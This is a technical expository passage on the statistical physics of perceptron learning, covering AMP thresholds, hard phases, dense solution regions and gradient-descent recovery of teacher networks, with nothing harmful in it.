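Like belief propagation, AMP refines its estimates of the weights' averages in rounds. In large networks, a short recursion called state evolution predicts its progress exactly. In any round, the field acting on weight i behaves like λw*_i + √λ·z, a signal proportional to the teacher's weight plus Gaussian noise, and the new estimate is the hyperbolic tangent of this field. The overlap with the teacher is therefore

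p = E tanh(λ + √λ·z).

The patterns then produce the signal strength for the next round,

λ = α·√(2/(π(1 − p)))·E[g(√p·z)],

where g(x) is the Gaussian density at x divided by the probability that a Gaussian variable exceeds x.

AMP starts with no information about the teacher, so p = 0 and λ = 2α/π. This λ is positive because the patterns, once multiplied by their labels, are positively correlated with the teacher. The overlap then rises with each iteration until it reaches a fixed point. Benedetti and colleagues stress that the fixed points of state evolution are exactly the points where F is flat. AMP starts from the left, so it stops at the first maximum it reaches, even at densities where the teacher's maximum is higher. Physicists call this a metastable state, and they call the densities at which it blocks recovery the hard phase.

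As the density rises, the lower maximum moves right and the dip that separates it from the teacher moves left. At 1.37 the maximum is at p = 0.77 and the dip at 0.96. They merge when some p satisfies both

F′(p) = 0 and F″(p) = 0.

The density where this happens is the spinodal. One can find it by choosing p between 0 and 1, solving the first equation for λ, and then using the second to get the only density at which p is a fixed point. This density rises from 1.453 at p = 0.831 to 1.488 at p = 0.876, peaks at the spinodal value of 1.493 at p ≈ 0.894, and falls to 1.366 by p = 0.962. Above 1.493, the teacher is the only fixed point, so F increases all the way to p = 1 and AMP reaches it.

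Solving the recursion gives AMP's final state. The last two columns describe the binary vector formed by the signs of AMP's estimates.

| Density | Final overlap p | Signs that match the teacher | Errors on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.55 | 84% | 26% |
| 1.22 | 0.68 | 89% | 22% |
| 1.37 | 0.77 | 92% | 18% |
| 1.45 | 0.83 | 94% | 15% |
| just below 1.493 | 0.89 | 96% | 12% |
| above 1.493 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

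In the hard phase, AMP recovers most of the signs but fails to correct the last few per cent. The number of other solutions drops to zero at a density of 1.245, but AMP's estimates keep improving smoothly past that density until they jump at 1.493.

*Typology of phase transitions in Bayesian inference problems* (2018) points out that the recovery spinodal of planted problems has no counterpart in problems with random constraints, just as the satisfiability threshold has no counterpart in planted ones. The spinodal value of 1.49 therefore can't be used to predict how well algorithms memorise random labels.

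### The teacher is isolated on both sides of 1.49

Isolation does not explain why the teacher is hard to find, because the teacher remains isolated even at densities where recovery is easy. At every density, p = 1 is a local maximum of F, and the teacher becomes more isolated as examples accumulate. By the first-moment count of its neighbours, no other solution lies within about 3.7 per cent of the weights at a density of 1.2, or within 8.8 per cent at 1.4. Above 1.448 the expected number of other solutions at every distance tends to zero, which gives an elementary proof that the teacher is the only solution there. AMP still fails between 1.448 and 1.493, and starts to succeed only above 1.493.

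AMP can reach an isolated vector because it adjusts all N averages together, with the labels pulling each one towards the teacher's sign, instead of moving from one solution to the next. Benedetti and colleagues note that isolation even helps at the end. Since no other weight vector near the teacher fits the labels, the estimates at the fixed point p = 1 all go to −1 or +1, and AMP returns a binary weight vector rather than averages between those values.

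This doesn't contradict the theorem of Gong and his co-authors that stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated solutions. Their proof uses random labels and adds a little noise to the patterns, after which an isolated solution typically no longer fits. If a teacher relabels the noisy patterns, its own weights still fit them, so a stable algorithm that searches for the teacher's weights can give the same answer on both sets of patterns.

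### Fitting the labels without identifying the teacher

Below a density of 1.245, a student can still search for any weights that fit the examples, and the rare dense regions matter again. Using groups of four solutions, Benedetti and colleagues estimated that an overlap gap opens at a density of 1.15. Malatesta and colleagues obtained 1.154 from a similar calculation. The figure for random labels is 0.784, so dense regions persist to much higher densities when the labels follow a consistent rule.

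Neither estimate is exact. A group of five solutions contains groups of four, so the true gap threshold cannot rise as the groups get larger. The replica-symmetric estimates fall at first but then rise, so they cannot all be correct. Malatesta and his co-authors therefore take the lowest value as an upper bound and expect further replica symmetry breaking to correct the estimates.

With these estimates, the teacher-student problem has four ranges of density, as Malatesta and his co-authors describe them:

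- Below 1.15, a wide region of solutions coexists with isolated ones, and search is easy, at least away from the upper end.
- Between 1.15 and 1.245, solutions other than the teacher still exist, but only isolated ones, or small groups of them, behind an overlap gap.
- Between 1.245 and 1.49, only the teacher fits, and no efficient algorithm is known to find it.
- Above 1.49, AMP recovers the teacher, which also solves the search problem.

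Solver experiments only roughly match these calculations. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, heuristic solvers work below a density of about 1.0 and again above about 1.5. Between 1.0 and 1.15, the solvers fail even though the calculations show no obstacle. The mismatch is much smaller with random labels, where the best solvers reach about 0.75 and the estimated gap opens at 0.78.

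A student who accepts some errors on the training examples can still make progress in the hard range. Malatesta and colleagues gave each misclassified example a finite penalty instead of forbidding errors. They found that at 1.15 the wide region moves up to a positive training error rather than vanishing. With a penalty of 5 per error, pairs of low-error vectors develop a gap only at 1.195, and the gap first appears between vectors that differ in 0.6 per cent of their weights.

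To test how well the vectors in these regions predict new labels, they drew pairs of students with a fixed mutual overlap at a density of 1.3. Students that are far apart don't pick out any particular region, and as their overlap approaches 1 they describe an isolated vector. Generalisation is best at an intermediate overlap. Students drawn from these regions make fewer errors on new inputs than typical vectors drawn with the same penalty. Reinforced AMP, run with the finite penalty, found vectors of this kind throughout the density range from 1.15 to 1.49.

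### How the output function moves the threshold

For sign outputs, AMP needs only about 20 per cent more examples than the minimum. With a different output function, the ratio of the number AMP needs to the minimum can be arbitrarily large. This is because of the shape of F near p = 0, where AMP starts.

Suppose both labels are equally common. Let m be the average response h of the teacher to inputs labelled +1, and let 1 + c be the average of h² over the same inputs. For small p, the expansion by Benedetti and colleagues says that F has slope αm²/2. If m = 0, it becomes

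F(p) ≈ (1 − α) ln 2 + (αc² − 1)·p²/4.

Among inputs labelled +1, the average of the k-th entry is m·w*_k/√N, and the average product of entries i and j is c·w*_i·w*_j/N. A student can estimate both averages from the data. If m is not zero, F slopes upwards at p = 0 and AMP begins to learn at once. For the sign function, m is 0.80.

If m is zero, p = 0 is a fixed point, and AMP does no better than guessing until the density exceeds 1/c². This happens in the symmetric perceptron, where the teacher outputs +1 when h lies between −κ and κ and −1 otherwise, with κ = 0.674 so that the labels balance. Because h and −h get the same label, m is zero. Inputs labelled +1 have an average h² of 0.143, so c = −0.857 and AMP stays at zero overlap up to a density of 1.36. The entropy of that uninformed state, (1 − α) ln 2, falls below the teacher's earlier, at a density of 1. The student can recover the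 weights only up to an overall sign, because −w* produces the same labels as w*.

Both statistics vanish in the reversed wedge perceptron when γ = √(2 ln 2), about 1.177. Its output is the sign of h(h − γ)(h + γ), so inputs are labelled +1 if h is above γ or between −γ and 0. Inputs with h above γ make up 12 per cent of the total and have an average h of 1.67, while those with h between −γ and 0 make up 38 per cent and average −0.52. Weighted by their shares, the two averages cancel exactly, so m is zero. Since the output is an odd function of h, c is also zero. Neither the averages nor the correlations then carry any information about the teacher, and p = 0 remains a stable fixed point at every density.

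Close to this value, Benedetti and colleagues found that the AMP threshold grows as

α ≈ 0.68/ε, where ε = |γ − √(2 ln 2)|.

The threshold rises to about 7 examples per weight when γ is within 0.1 of the critical value, and to about 68 when γ is within 0.01. In simulations of AMP on networks with N = 5,000 weights, with 20 random instances at each setting, the change from failure to success followed the predicted curve as γ varied. The threshold is a limit on what AMP can extract from the labels, and does not measure how many examples determine the teacher.

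The square wave perceptron, whose output alternates over bands of width δ, has the same effect without fine tuning. The average response of inputs labelled +1 is about (4/δ)·e^(−π²/(2δ²)) in size, which is 0.029 at δ = 1 and 2 × 10^(−8) at δ = 0.5. As the bands narrow, the number of examples AMP needs grows without bound, while the density at which the teacher becomes the only solution falls to 1, the information-theoretic minimum. For very wide bands, both thresholds return to their values for the sign function.

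Search also gets harder. Benedetti and colleagues showed that narrow bands create a low-density overlap gap with a teacher, as they do with random labels. Stable algorithms should then fail to find any solution at almost every density below the teacher threshold, and AMP cannot recover the teacher above it until the density is very large. Benedetti and colleagues suggest using the model in cryptography, where functions should be easy to compute and hard to invert.

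Typical solutions are isolated with both the sign function and the square wave, so their geometry doesn't account for these differences. The two functions differ in how much the labels reveal to a student that starts with no information about the teacher's weights.

### Glassy states in the hard phase

Antenucci, Franz and colleagues (2018), in *On the glassy nature of the hard phase in inference problems*, tested whether taking clusters into account, as survey propagation does in 3-SAT, would help AMP in a hard phase. They studied the recovery of a hidden vector x from noisy measurements of every product x_i·x_j, where each entry of x is 0 with high probability and otherwise +1 or −1. This problem has the same two competing maxima as the perceptron, and more noise has the same effect here as fewer examples in the perceptron.

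They found that the metastable state in which AMP gets stuck consists of exponentially many separate states, much like the clusters of a constraint satisfaction problem. AMP treats them as one. Approximate survey propagation, a more elaborate version of AMP, describes them properly. Its parameter s controls how the states are weighted, and at s = 1 the algorithm reduces to AMP.

At every noise level Antenucci and his co-authors examined, s = 1 gave the smallest error, so the elaborate version never recovered the signal better than the algorithm with the wrong description of the landscape. This fits an earlier theorem that AMP is optimal among local algorithms that run for a bounded number of rounds. They read their result as further evidence that no efficient algorithm succeeds in the hard phase, though they admit that nobody has a physical explanation of why.

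The separate states also persist at noise levels slightly below AMP's threshold, where AMP recovers the signal, so as noise increases, the landscape becomes glassy before AMP fails. A method that explores the landscape by small random moves might get trapped at these noise levels, and Antenucci and his co-authors warned that Monte Carlo sampling may therefore do worse than AMP.

Catania, Decelle and Seoane (2023), in *The Copycat Perceptron*, found this behaviour in the binary perceptron. Their students learn by simulated annealing, with a penalty for each misclassified example proportional to how far the response is on the wrong side of zero. They did not use the number of errors as the penalty because the system would then stay frozen at every temperature. Malatesta and colleagues later found that, for any penalty that grows as a power of the distance from zero, freezing at positive temperature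 disappears once the exponent exceeds 1/2.

Even with the smoother cost, annealing a single student failed in the range where AMP recovers the teacher. Catania and his co-authors traced the failure to metastable glassy states, which don't dominate the equilibrium but trap the search long enough to make recovery impractical. When they made several students attract one another, much as in the coupled-replica annealing on random labels, the students reached the teacher easily. At positive temperature, the attraction also shifts the transitions to lower densities, so coupled students need fewer examples than a single one.

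These results support a conjecture that annealing with enough coupled students performs as well as AMP, but they don't suggest that it performs better. In the binary perceptron with sign outputs, no known efficient algorithm recovers the teacher between 1.245 and 1.49 training examples per weight.

### Lattice reduction and exact outputs

In some inference problems, polynomial-time algorithms can succeed despite the spinodal. In planted XORSAT, a metastable state blocks message passing far beyond any fixed density, but Gaussian elimination still solves the problem. Recovering binary weights is another example if the teacher reveals the exact value of its response h rather than only its sign.

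When outputs are exact, one example is enough in principle to identify the teacher, because with Gaussian inputs two different sign vectors almost surely give different sums. AMP needs many more. The signal strength in its state evolution is λ = α/(1 − p), and the lower fixed point disappears only above a density of about 0.48 examples per weight. AMP would therefore need about 480 examples to recover 1,000 weights.

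The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm (LLL), which looks for short vectors in a lattice, can recover the teacher from that single example. Let Y be the sum of w*_i·x_i. The lattice consists of all vectors

(a₁, …, a_N, K·(a₁x₁ + … + a_N x_N − a₀Y)),

where the a's are integers and K is a huge number. Taking a_i = w*_i and a₀ = 1 makes the last entry zero and gives a vector of length √N. Any combination that misses an exact relation has an enormous last entry, because K multiplies the error.

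LLL runs in polynomial time and finds a vector at most about 2^(N/2) times as long as the shortest one. About 2^(N²/2) integer combinations are short enough that LLL could return them instead of the correct one, and each is close enough to an exact relation with probability of order 1/K, up to smaller factors. So K has to exceed roughly 2^(N²/2) for the only remaining short vectors to be multiples of the one that contains the teacher's weights.

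LLL needs the inputs and the output to about N²/2 binary digits, which is 5,000 digits for a network of 100 weights. Noise far too small to affect AMP would destroy the relation that LLL relies on. The sign perceptron outputs only one bit of the sum, so this construction cannot be applied to it.

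## Gradient training on random labels

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers a smooth loss function, which measures the network's errors. A binary weight can't move a small distance, so binary networks need a modified version. Gradient descent works unmodified on real-valued weights, but the geometry of the solutions is different, because any solution that meets every constraint with some margin has other solutions right next to it.

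For binary weights, experiments are consistent with gradient methods failing to fit the data before the dense regions of solutions break up. The same calculation for continuous weights gives a density that simple algorithms easily exceed.

### Real numbers behind binary weights

BinaryNet, a method from 2016, stores a real number θᵢ for each weight and uses only its sign, wᵢ, to compute the network's output. The sign function is flat except at its jump, so an exact gradient would never change θᵢ. BinaryNet therefore computes the gradient with respect to wᵢ and applies it to θᵢ as if the two were the same number, a trick known as the straight-through gradient. For a single neuron, a pattern x with label y and response h changes θᵢ by

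η·g(Δ)·y·xᵢ/√N,

where Δ = y·h, g(Δ) is the steepness with which the loss falls at Δ, and η sets the step size.

This differs from flipping one weight at a time. Suppose 10,000 hidden numbers are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and one step moves each of them by 0.001 in a random direction. About five cross zero, so five weights flip together. The other 9,995 also keep their small changes, which can add up to a flip many steps later. Annealing can't accumulate small changes this way, because its state consists only of the current signs. As the hidden numbers change, the network can also pass through sign vectors with many errors, so training doesn't need a chain of solutions or near-solutions to succeed.

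The choice of loss determines which patterns change the hidden numbers. If the loss is zero for every correct pattern and grows linearly with the size of an error, only misclassified patterns change them. Training with this loss is essentially the integer-counter rule with p = 0, which took exponential time at every density tested. With the cross-entropy loss, ln(1 + e^(−γΔ))/γ, patterns that are barely correct also change the hidden numbers. For γ = 1, the size of the loss's slope, g, is 0.73 at Δ = −1, 0.50 at Δ = 0 and 0.27 at Δ = 1. SBPI, the much faster counter rule, also makes updates on barely correct patterns.

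Another way to get a usable gradient is to make the binary weights random and train their averages. Let weight i be +1 with probability (1 + mᵢ)/2, independently of the others. If every label is +1, the response to a pattern is then roughly Gaussian, with mean a = Σmᵢxᵢ/√N and variance s² equal to 1 minus the average of mᵢ². The random weights classify the pattern correctly with probability Φ(a/s). Training raises the sum of ln Φ(a/s) over all patterns, and the gradient for one pattern is

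[φ(a/s) / (s·Φ(a/s))] · [xᵢ/√N + a·mᵢ/(N·s²)].

The first bracket is the pattern's contribution in belief propagation. The last term moves mᵢ away from zero if the pattern is classified correctly on average and towards zero if it is misclassified, so the signs of the weights become more certain as the errors disappear.

This objective favours dense regions. If every average is 0.9 or −0.9, a random draw differs from the most likely vector in 5 per cent of its weights. The score is high only if most such draws classify most patterns correctly, so an isolated solution has little advantage over its neighbours until the averages are very close to ±1.

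### Dense regions and the limit of BinaryNet

Comparing training with geometry requires an estimate of where the dense regions end. In *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks*, Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021) found one that is easier to compute than the earlier local-entropy calculations. They took a typical solution with a given margin and counted the zero-margin solutions around it. At a density of 0.5 in the binary perceptron, a typical solution with a margin of 0.02 has a small, dense ball of solutions around it, then a range of distances with none. Once the margin exceeds about 0.04, the count rises steadily with distance. The largest margin possible at this density is about 0.418.

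As the density rises, the largest available margin falls. At a density of about 0.73, even the solutions with the largest margin no longer have a steadily rising count. This is a little below the earlier estimate of 0.77, as expected, because the method considers only typical solutions at each margin and so can miss more crowded ones.

The calculation extends to a tree committee machine, a network whose hidden units each receive a separate group of inputs and whose output is the sign of a fixed combination of the hidden units' outputs. With binary weights, random labels and a very large number of hidden units, the dense regions are predicted to break up at a density of 0.773 for rectified linear units (ReLU), which output max(0, x), but at 0.558 for units that output the sign of x.

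Baldassi and his co-authors also trained deeper binary networks with BinaryNet, using image labels instead of random ones. A network with two hidden layers of 101 units, trained to separate odd from even handwritten digits, reached zero error in every run with up to 1,521 images. With 784 pixels per image, the network has about 89,000 weights, so this limit is about 0.017 examples per weight. A network with two layers of 201 units reached only 100 images of clothing. Each run made 200 passes through the data. The solutions found were flat and far apart. Failure with so few examples per weight probably reflects the training procedure more than a shortage of dense regions.

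*Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2021) gives a more direct comparison by adding weights instead of removing examples. Each input has D random coordinates, and the network receives the signs of N random combinations of them, with one trainable binary weight for each combination. A teacher sets the labels using the original coordinates, but the student cannot copy the teacher's weights. When D is very large compared with the number of examples, the thresholds return to their values for random labels.

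With two examples per original coordinate, solutions exist once the network has about 0.96 weights per example, but dense regions appear only at about 1.10. The solver tests used 603 examples, three for each of 201 coordinates. In these small networks, four quite different methods (simulated annealing, SBPI, focusing belief propagation and the gradient method BinaryNet) all failed to find solutions until the network was large enough to have dense regions.

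A particular method may fail before it reaches an upper limit. In their replies to referees of a later paper, Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi noted that gradient descent usually stops working before the dense regions break up, and that they knew of no way to calculate the point at which it fails. Barbier suggests that such a gap could arise in the symmetric binary perceptron because barriers around a connected region can keep a local search from entering it from a random start. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* reports a comparable gap in a recurrent network, where simple dynamics reach dense clusters of fixed points only when the self-coupling is stronger than it needs to be for the clusters to appear.

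### Continuous weights and a star-shaped solution space

The negative perceptron is the simplest model in which continuous weights still give a non-convex problem. Its weight vector is real-valued and lies on a sphere of radius √N. Every response must be at least κ, where κ is negative, so the neuron may get any pattern wrong by up to |κ|.

With κ at zero or above, the solutions form a convex region, so the shortest arc between two solutions contains only solutions, and known algorithms work up to capacity. With κ below zero, each pattern removes a cap smaller than a hemisphere, and an arc between two solutions can pass through the missing cap. The simplest replica formula for the capacity is

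α = 1/E[max(z + κ, 0)²],

where z is a standard Gaussian variable. It gives the correct value of 2 at κ = 0. For negative margins it is only an upper bound, about 4.8 at κ = −0.5 and 44 at κ = −1.5.

Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*, calculated what happens along the arcs. Take two solutions with overlap q and responses h₁ and h₂ to some pattern. The point halfway between them, rescaled to lie on the sphere, has response

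(h₁ + h₂)/√(2(1 + q)).

If q = 0.3 and both solutions' responses to a pattern are −0.5, the midpoint's response is −0.62, which violates a margin of −0.5. Two typical solutions have enough patterns near this limit in common that the arc between them always contains errors. But if both solutions have a margin of at least −0.40, the midpoint satisfies the margin of −0.5.

Solutions with still higher margins can be joined by an error-free arc to almost every typical solution. At κ = −0.5 and a density of 1, this requires a margin of about −0.171. Two such arcs, meeting at a high-margin solution, then connect almost any two typical solutions. Mathematicians call a set with such a centre star-shaped. In the binary perceptron, high-margin solutions also lie at the centre of dense regions, but typical solutions are isolated from those regions at every positive density.

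The star shape lasts up to roughly the density where the simple replica description fails. Around and beyond this density, the training method determines whether a solution is still connected to the centre. Annesi and his co-authors compared three methods at κ = −0.5:

- The classic perceptron algorithm with small steps finds solutions with many responses right at the limit. These lose their error-free arcs to the centre first.
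- Slow simulated annealing finds nearly typical solutions, which lose their arcs close to the density where the simple replica description fails.
- Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a subset of the examples, finds solutions with higher margins when it uses the cross-entropy loss. Their arcs to the centre last longest, up to about the density where the dense region is predicted to break up.

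Independent SGD runs also ended at solutions joined by error-free arcs as soon as training could reach zero error. The predicted break-up therefore corresponds to a change in the solutions SGD finds, but SGD still finds solutions beyond it. In *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023) had already applied the binary-weight calculation to continuous weights and obtained a threshold that simple algorithms easily exceed.

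Entropy is the logarithm of the number of solutions when weights are binary, whereas for continuous weights it is the logarithm of a volume. It can therefore be negative in the continuous case even when there are many solutions, but not in the binary case while any solutions remain. It is still unexplained, however, why the break-up of dense regions stops predicting failure.

### Gaps between typical solutions

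In 2023 nobody knew the exact capacity of the negative perceptron, so it was unclear how far below it gradient descent stopped finding solutions. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2024) calculated the capacity in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* and described how typical solutions are arranged below it.

The map is based on the overlap between two solutions drawn at random. At low density, nearly all pairs have the same overlap. If the margin κ is only slightly negative, raising the density spreads the overlaps over a continuous range. Physicists interpret this as clusters nested within clusters and call it full replica symmetry breaking. If κ is very negative, the solutions first split into exponentially many groups, and then a few groups dominate, much as in k-SAT. Raising the density further leads to the Gardner transition, where each group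 breaks up into its own nested hierarchy. In the resulting Gardner phase, pairs from different groups have one low overlap, pairs from the same group have a range of higher overlaps, and no typical pair has an overlap in between.

This gap is weaker than the overlap gap property, which applies to all solutions, including rare ones. It still matters for incremental approximate message passing, an algorithm that El Alaoui and Sellke (2020) designed to follow the nested hierarchy in *Algorithmic pure states for the negative spherical perceptron*. The algorithm starts at the centre of the sphere and takes many small steps outwards, each selecting a smaller cluster inside the previous one, until it ends near the centre of one of the smallest clusters. If the overlaps of typical solutions form an unbroken range, the algorithm provably works up to capacity.

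A gap removes this guarantee, but it doesn't make the problem hard. Any solution at a stricter margin, or with extra patterns added, also solves the original problem. So for some instances in the gapped phases, one can tighten the margin or add patterns until the gap disappears, run the algorithm on this more constrained problem, and keep its answer. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi added this argument after a referee pointed out that the shape of their phase diagram implied it. An efficient algorithm can succeed by finding atypical solutions, as in the binary perceptron.

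The more recent limits that Huang, Sellke and Sun proved for Lipschitz algorithms also hold for weights on a sphere, whether or not typical solutions have a gap. Their control problem is simpler on the sphere because the weights don't have to end at ±1 and the full budget of 1/α is available for steering the responses. Sellke (2025) notes in *Tight Low Degree Hardness for Optimizing Pure Spherical Spin Glasses* that gradient descent belongs to this class of Lipschitz algorithms only when it runs for a short time, so the limits don't automatically apply to long training runs.

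### Gradient descent near the exact capacity

Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi found the capacity by calculating how quickly the entropy falls as the margin tightens. This rate grows as 1/(α_c − α) near the capacity α_c, so its inverse falls linearly to zero at α_c. For a wide tree committee with ReLU units, continuous weights and zero margin, the simplest replica estimate of the capacity is 2.934. Including one level of clusters lowers the estimate to 2.664, and the full hierarchy, approximated with 100 levels, lowers it to 2.650. The last correction is small, but it is needed to tell whether an algorithm that stopped just below 2.66 had reached capacity.

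They then ran gradient descent with the cross-entropy loss:

| Model | Number of weights | Maximum number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Negative perceptron, κ = −0.5 | 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 | 2 million |
| Negative perceptron, κ = −1.5 | 100, 150, 200 and 300 | 2 million |
| ReLU tree committee, 100 hidden units | 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 | 100,000 |

In all three cases, training began to fail below capacity, and the change from success to failure became sharper as the network grew. They concluded that gradient descent falls short of capacity whether or not typical solutions have a gap. They attribute this to gradient descent favouring highly atypical solutions, which become inaccessible before the last solutions disappear.

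The evidence that gradient descent falls short is good for runs of this length, but it doesn't establish a limit for longer ones. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi told the referees that the maximum number of steps was critical and that they had used as many as was feasible. Longer runs might change the result, as they did for annealing on 4-SAT, where the apparent threshold rose when the running time grew faster with problem size. The networks at κ = −1.5 are also very small, and a referee noticed that one run seemed to succeed above the calculated capacity, which can happen only because of finite size. In the committee, each hidden unit has 10 to 40 inputs, whereas the capacity calculation assumes infinitely many.

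Even how training handles the weights' length affects success, although it doesn't change the set of solutions. The theory fixes the length, but a gradient step changes it. For the negative perceptron, training worked better when the length could vary and the program rescaled the weights only to count errors. For the committee, rescaling after every step worked better.

### Steering gradient descent towards flat regions

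Since gradient descent already tends to find flat regions, one might expect it to reach higher densities if it targeted them deliberately. Entropy-biased gradient descent does so by replacing the loss L(w) with

F(w) = −ln ∫ exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2)·‖w − w′‖²) dw′.

The integral is large if many weight vectors w′ near w have a low loss, so F is a smooth version of negative local entropy. Its gradient is γ(w − ⟨w′⟩), where ⟨w′⟩ is the average of the nearby vectors, weighted as in the integral. An inner loop of noisy gradient steps estimates this average, and the outer step then moves w towards it. Width matters a great deal in high dimensions because a valley twice as wide as another in each of 1,000 directions has 2^1000 times the volume.

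Replicated gradient descent avoids the inner loop by training y copies of the network together on the loss

Σ L(wᵃ) + (γ/2)·Σ ‖wᵃ − w̄‖²,

where w̄ is the average of the copies. Each copy follows its own gradient and a pull towards the average. Raising γ during training brings the copies together, as in coupled annealing.

With continuous weights, some evidence suggests that such steering changes the solutions more than the limit. In their study of overparametrised networks, Baldassi and colleagues compared SGD with a continuous-weight version of focusing belief propagation, which also targets dense regions. They used a tree committee with nine sign units and 10,005 examples, again with labels from a teacher on 2,001 hidden coordinates. To give SGD a usable gradient, they replaced each sign with a smooth step that became steeper during training. Both methods failed on most instances when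 the network had fewer than about 3,600 weights, or 0.36 per example. Focusing belief propagation found flatter solutions that made slightly fewer errors on new examples, but didn't need fewer weights.

Baldassi and his co-authors took 0.36 as an estimate of where the dense regions appear. They inferred it from the solvers' failure, so it can't also be evidence that the solvers fail where those regions appear. It is more informative that SGD solutions from different starting points were still far apart at this threshold. In a convex problem, they would close in on a single point as the last solutions disappeared, so solutions probably still exist in somewhat smaller networks where both methods fail.

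### Optimisers and starting points in deeper networks

In the same study, Baldassi and his co-authors increased the width of deeper networks trained on real images. Many settings of the weights give the same network, so they rescaled the hidden units and matched them up before measuring the distance between two solutions. As in the committee, solutions were flat and far apart even in the smallest networks that could fit the data.

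The width needed to fit the data depended on how training was done. A network with five hidden layers learned to separate odd from even digits in 10,000 images, each reduced to ten numbers. It started to reach zero error at a different size when training began from random weights than when it began from weights deliberately chosen to lead to poor solutions. The other network had four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image, and one fully connected layer. Its width was proportional to a number C. On a standard set of colour photographs, plain SGD fitted the training images from C = 50, but Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, needed C = 60.

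The solutions that exist for a given network and set of images don't depend on the optimiser or starting point. Their geometry can at most set an upper limit that all these methods share, so it can't explain why SGD succeeds and Adam fails at C = 55.

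## Gradient recovery of a teacher network

To recover a teacher network, gradient descent has to move towards the teacher's weight vector from a random starting point almost perpendicular to it. For continuous weights, success depends mainly on whether the slope or curvature of the loss points towards the teacher along the path training takes. Training can succeed even when the loss has a great many separate minima.

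### Phase retrieval and threshold states

Phase retrieval means recovering a vector w* from the absolute value of its response h to each of many random inputs. The problem arises in imaging, where intensity is easier to measure than phase. In neural-network terms, the teacher is a single neuron that outputs h², with real-valued weights w* of fixed length. Below 0.5 examples per weight, no method does better than guessing. Above 1, the examples determine the teacher up to its overall sign, and AMP recovers it above 1.13.

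Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. A random start has an overlap of about 1/√N with the teacher, and since w* and −w* give the same labels, the slope of the loss points only weakly towards either. In *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks*, Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2020) tracked the loss during gradient flow in networks with 16,384 weights. The loss first dropped to a plateau. With 6 examples per weight it stayed there, with 12 some runs escaped, and with 18 and 24 it soon fell to zero. Runs on shuffled labels, which contain no information about a teacher, settled at the same plateau.

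Physicists call the configurations on this plateau threshold states. Whether they trap the student depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each of its eigenvalues is the curvature along one direction, the eigenvector, and a negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards there. In a threshold state, the eigenvalues form a continuous band whose lower edge is at zero. With enough examples, one eigenvalue separates from the band and becomes negative, which is called a BBP transition after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché. The student can then leave the plateau along the corresponding eigenvector, which points partly towards the teacher.

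Sarao Mannelli and his co-authors used an approximate replica calculation to predict that this transition would occur at 13.8 examples per weight, about 12 times what AMP requires. But in networks of up to 8,192 weights, most runs succeeded by about 7 examples per weight, and the researchers could not explain the discrepancy.

### A direction that appears early and then disappears

In *From Zero to Hero*, Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024) traced the early successes to the start of training. They divided each example's loss by 1 + y², where y is the teacher's output, so that rare extreme outputs would not dominate. Above 1.13 examples per weight, the Hessian of this loss at a random starting point already has a downhill direction towards the teacher. The match with AMP's threshold seems accidental, since the 1.13 figure changes with the choice of loss.

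As the loss falls, this direction disappears. Threshold states have it only above 6.55. The earlier prediction of 13.8 is not directly comparable because it was for a different loss. Between 1.13 and 6.55, the direction in an infinitely large network disappears before the overlap can grow large. The overlap starts at about 1/√N and grows exponentially, so the time it takes to approach 1 is proportional to ln N. It has to grow about 45-fold with 2,048 weights and 1,000-fold with a million, but the larger network takes less than twice as long. Even very large networks can therefore succeed well below the theoretical threshold.

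Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by holding the overlap at zero for 60,000 steps before releasing the student. This removed the early advantage, and the success rates for different network sizes converged at about 5.5 examples per weight. When they instead started the student along the lowest-curvature direction of the initial Hessian, it recovered the teacher from about 2.14 examples per weight. The loss function was the same in both experiments, so its minima alone cannot determine the threshold.

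### Success while minima remain

*Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli, 2026) calculates the expected number of minima for the same loss with a = 0.01, using the Kac–Rice formula, which counts points where the slope vanishes. Among minima with zero overlap, those with the highest loss become unstable towards the teacher at 2.76 examples per weight, and those with the lowest loss at 4.39. The expected number of minima nevertheless remains exponential in N up to 7.49 examples per weight, because the formula describes only the band of eigenvalues. It misses a single eigenvalue outside the band, and so it still counts the unstable points as minima.

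In simulations with 512 weights, again with a constrained start, gradient descent began to succeed close to the point where the most numerous minima become unstable. An earlier analysis of several network sizes had put this transition at about 4.0. At that value, the calculation still predicts stable minima with lower loss than the most numerous ones, so gradient descent can recover the teacher before all the bad minima have disappeared. However, the calculation is not a proof, and a few rare instances may account for a large expected number of minima.

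Failed runs ended in minima whose loss, Hessian and outputs closely matched the predictions for the most numerous kind of minimum. In the binary perceptron, by contrast, successful algorithms don't find the typical solutions.

### Easy and hard directions in two-layer networks

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, proved part of this picture for two-layer networks with a fixed number of hidden units. Their teacher depends on the input through only a few directions, some easy to learn and some hard. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are the input's components along two perpendicular directions, and the label is

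y = z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂.

Let u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Then y = √2·u + (u² − v²)/2. The label is correlated with u, so a few gradient steps are enough to start learning that direction. The label doesn't change when v changes sign, so v is hard to learn. Once the student has learned u, the label determines v², and learning v becomes phase retrieval.

Montanari and Wang proved that after any fixed number of gradient descent steps, the weights of a large network are still nearly perpendicular to the hard directions. They also proved that above a certain number of examples per input coordinate, the Hessian along the training path has negative eigenvalues whose eigenvectors point towards the hard directions. They argue heuristically, with support from simulations, that gradient descent then follows these directions to the teacher in about ln N steps.

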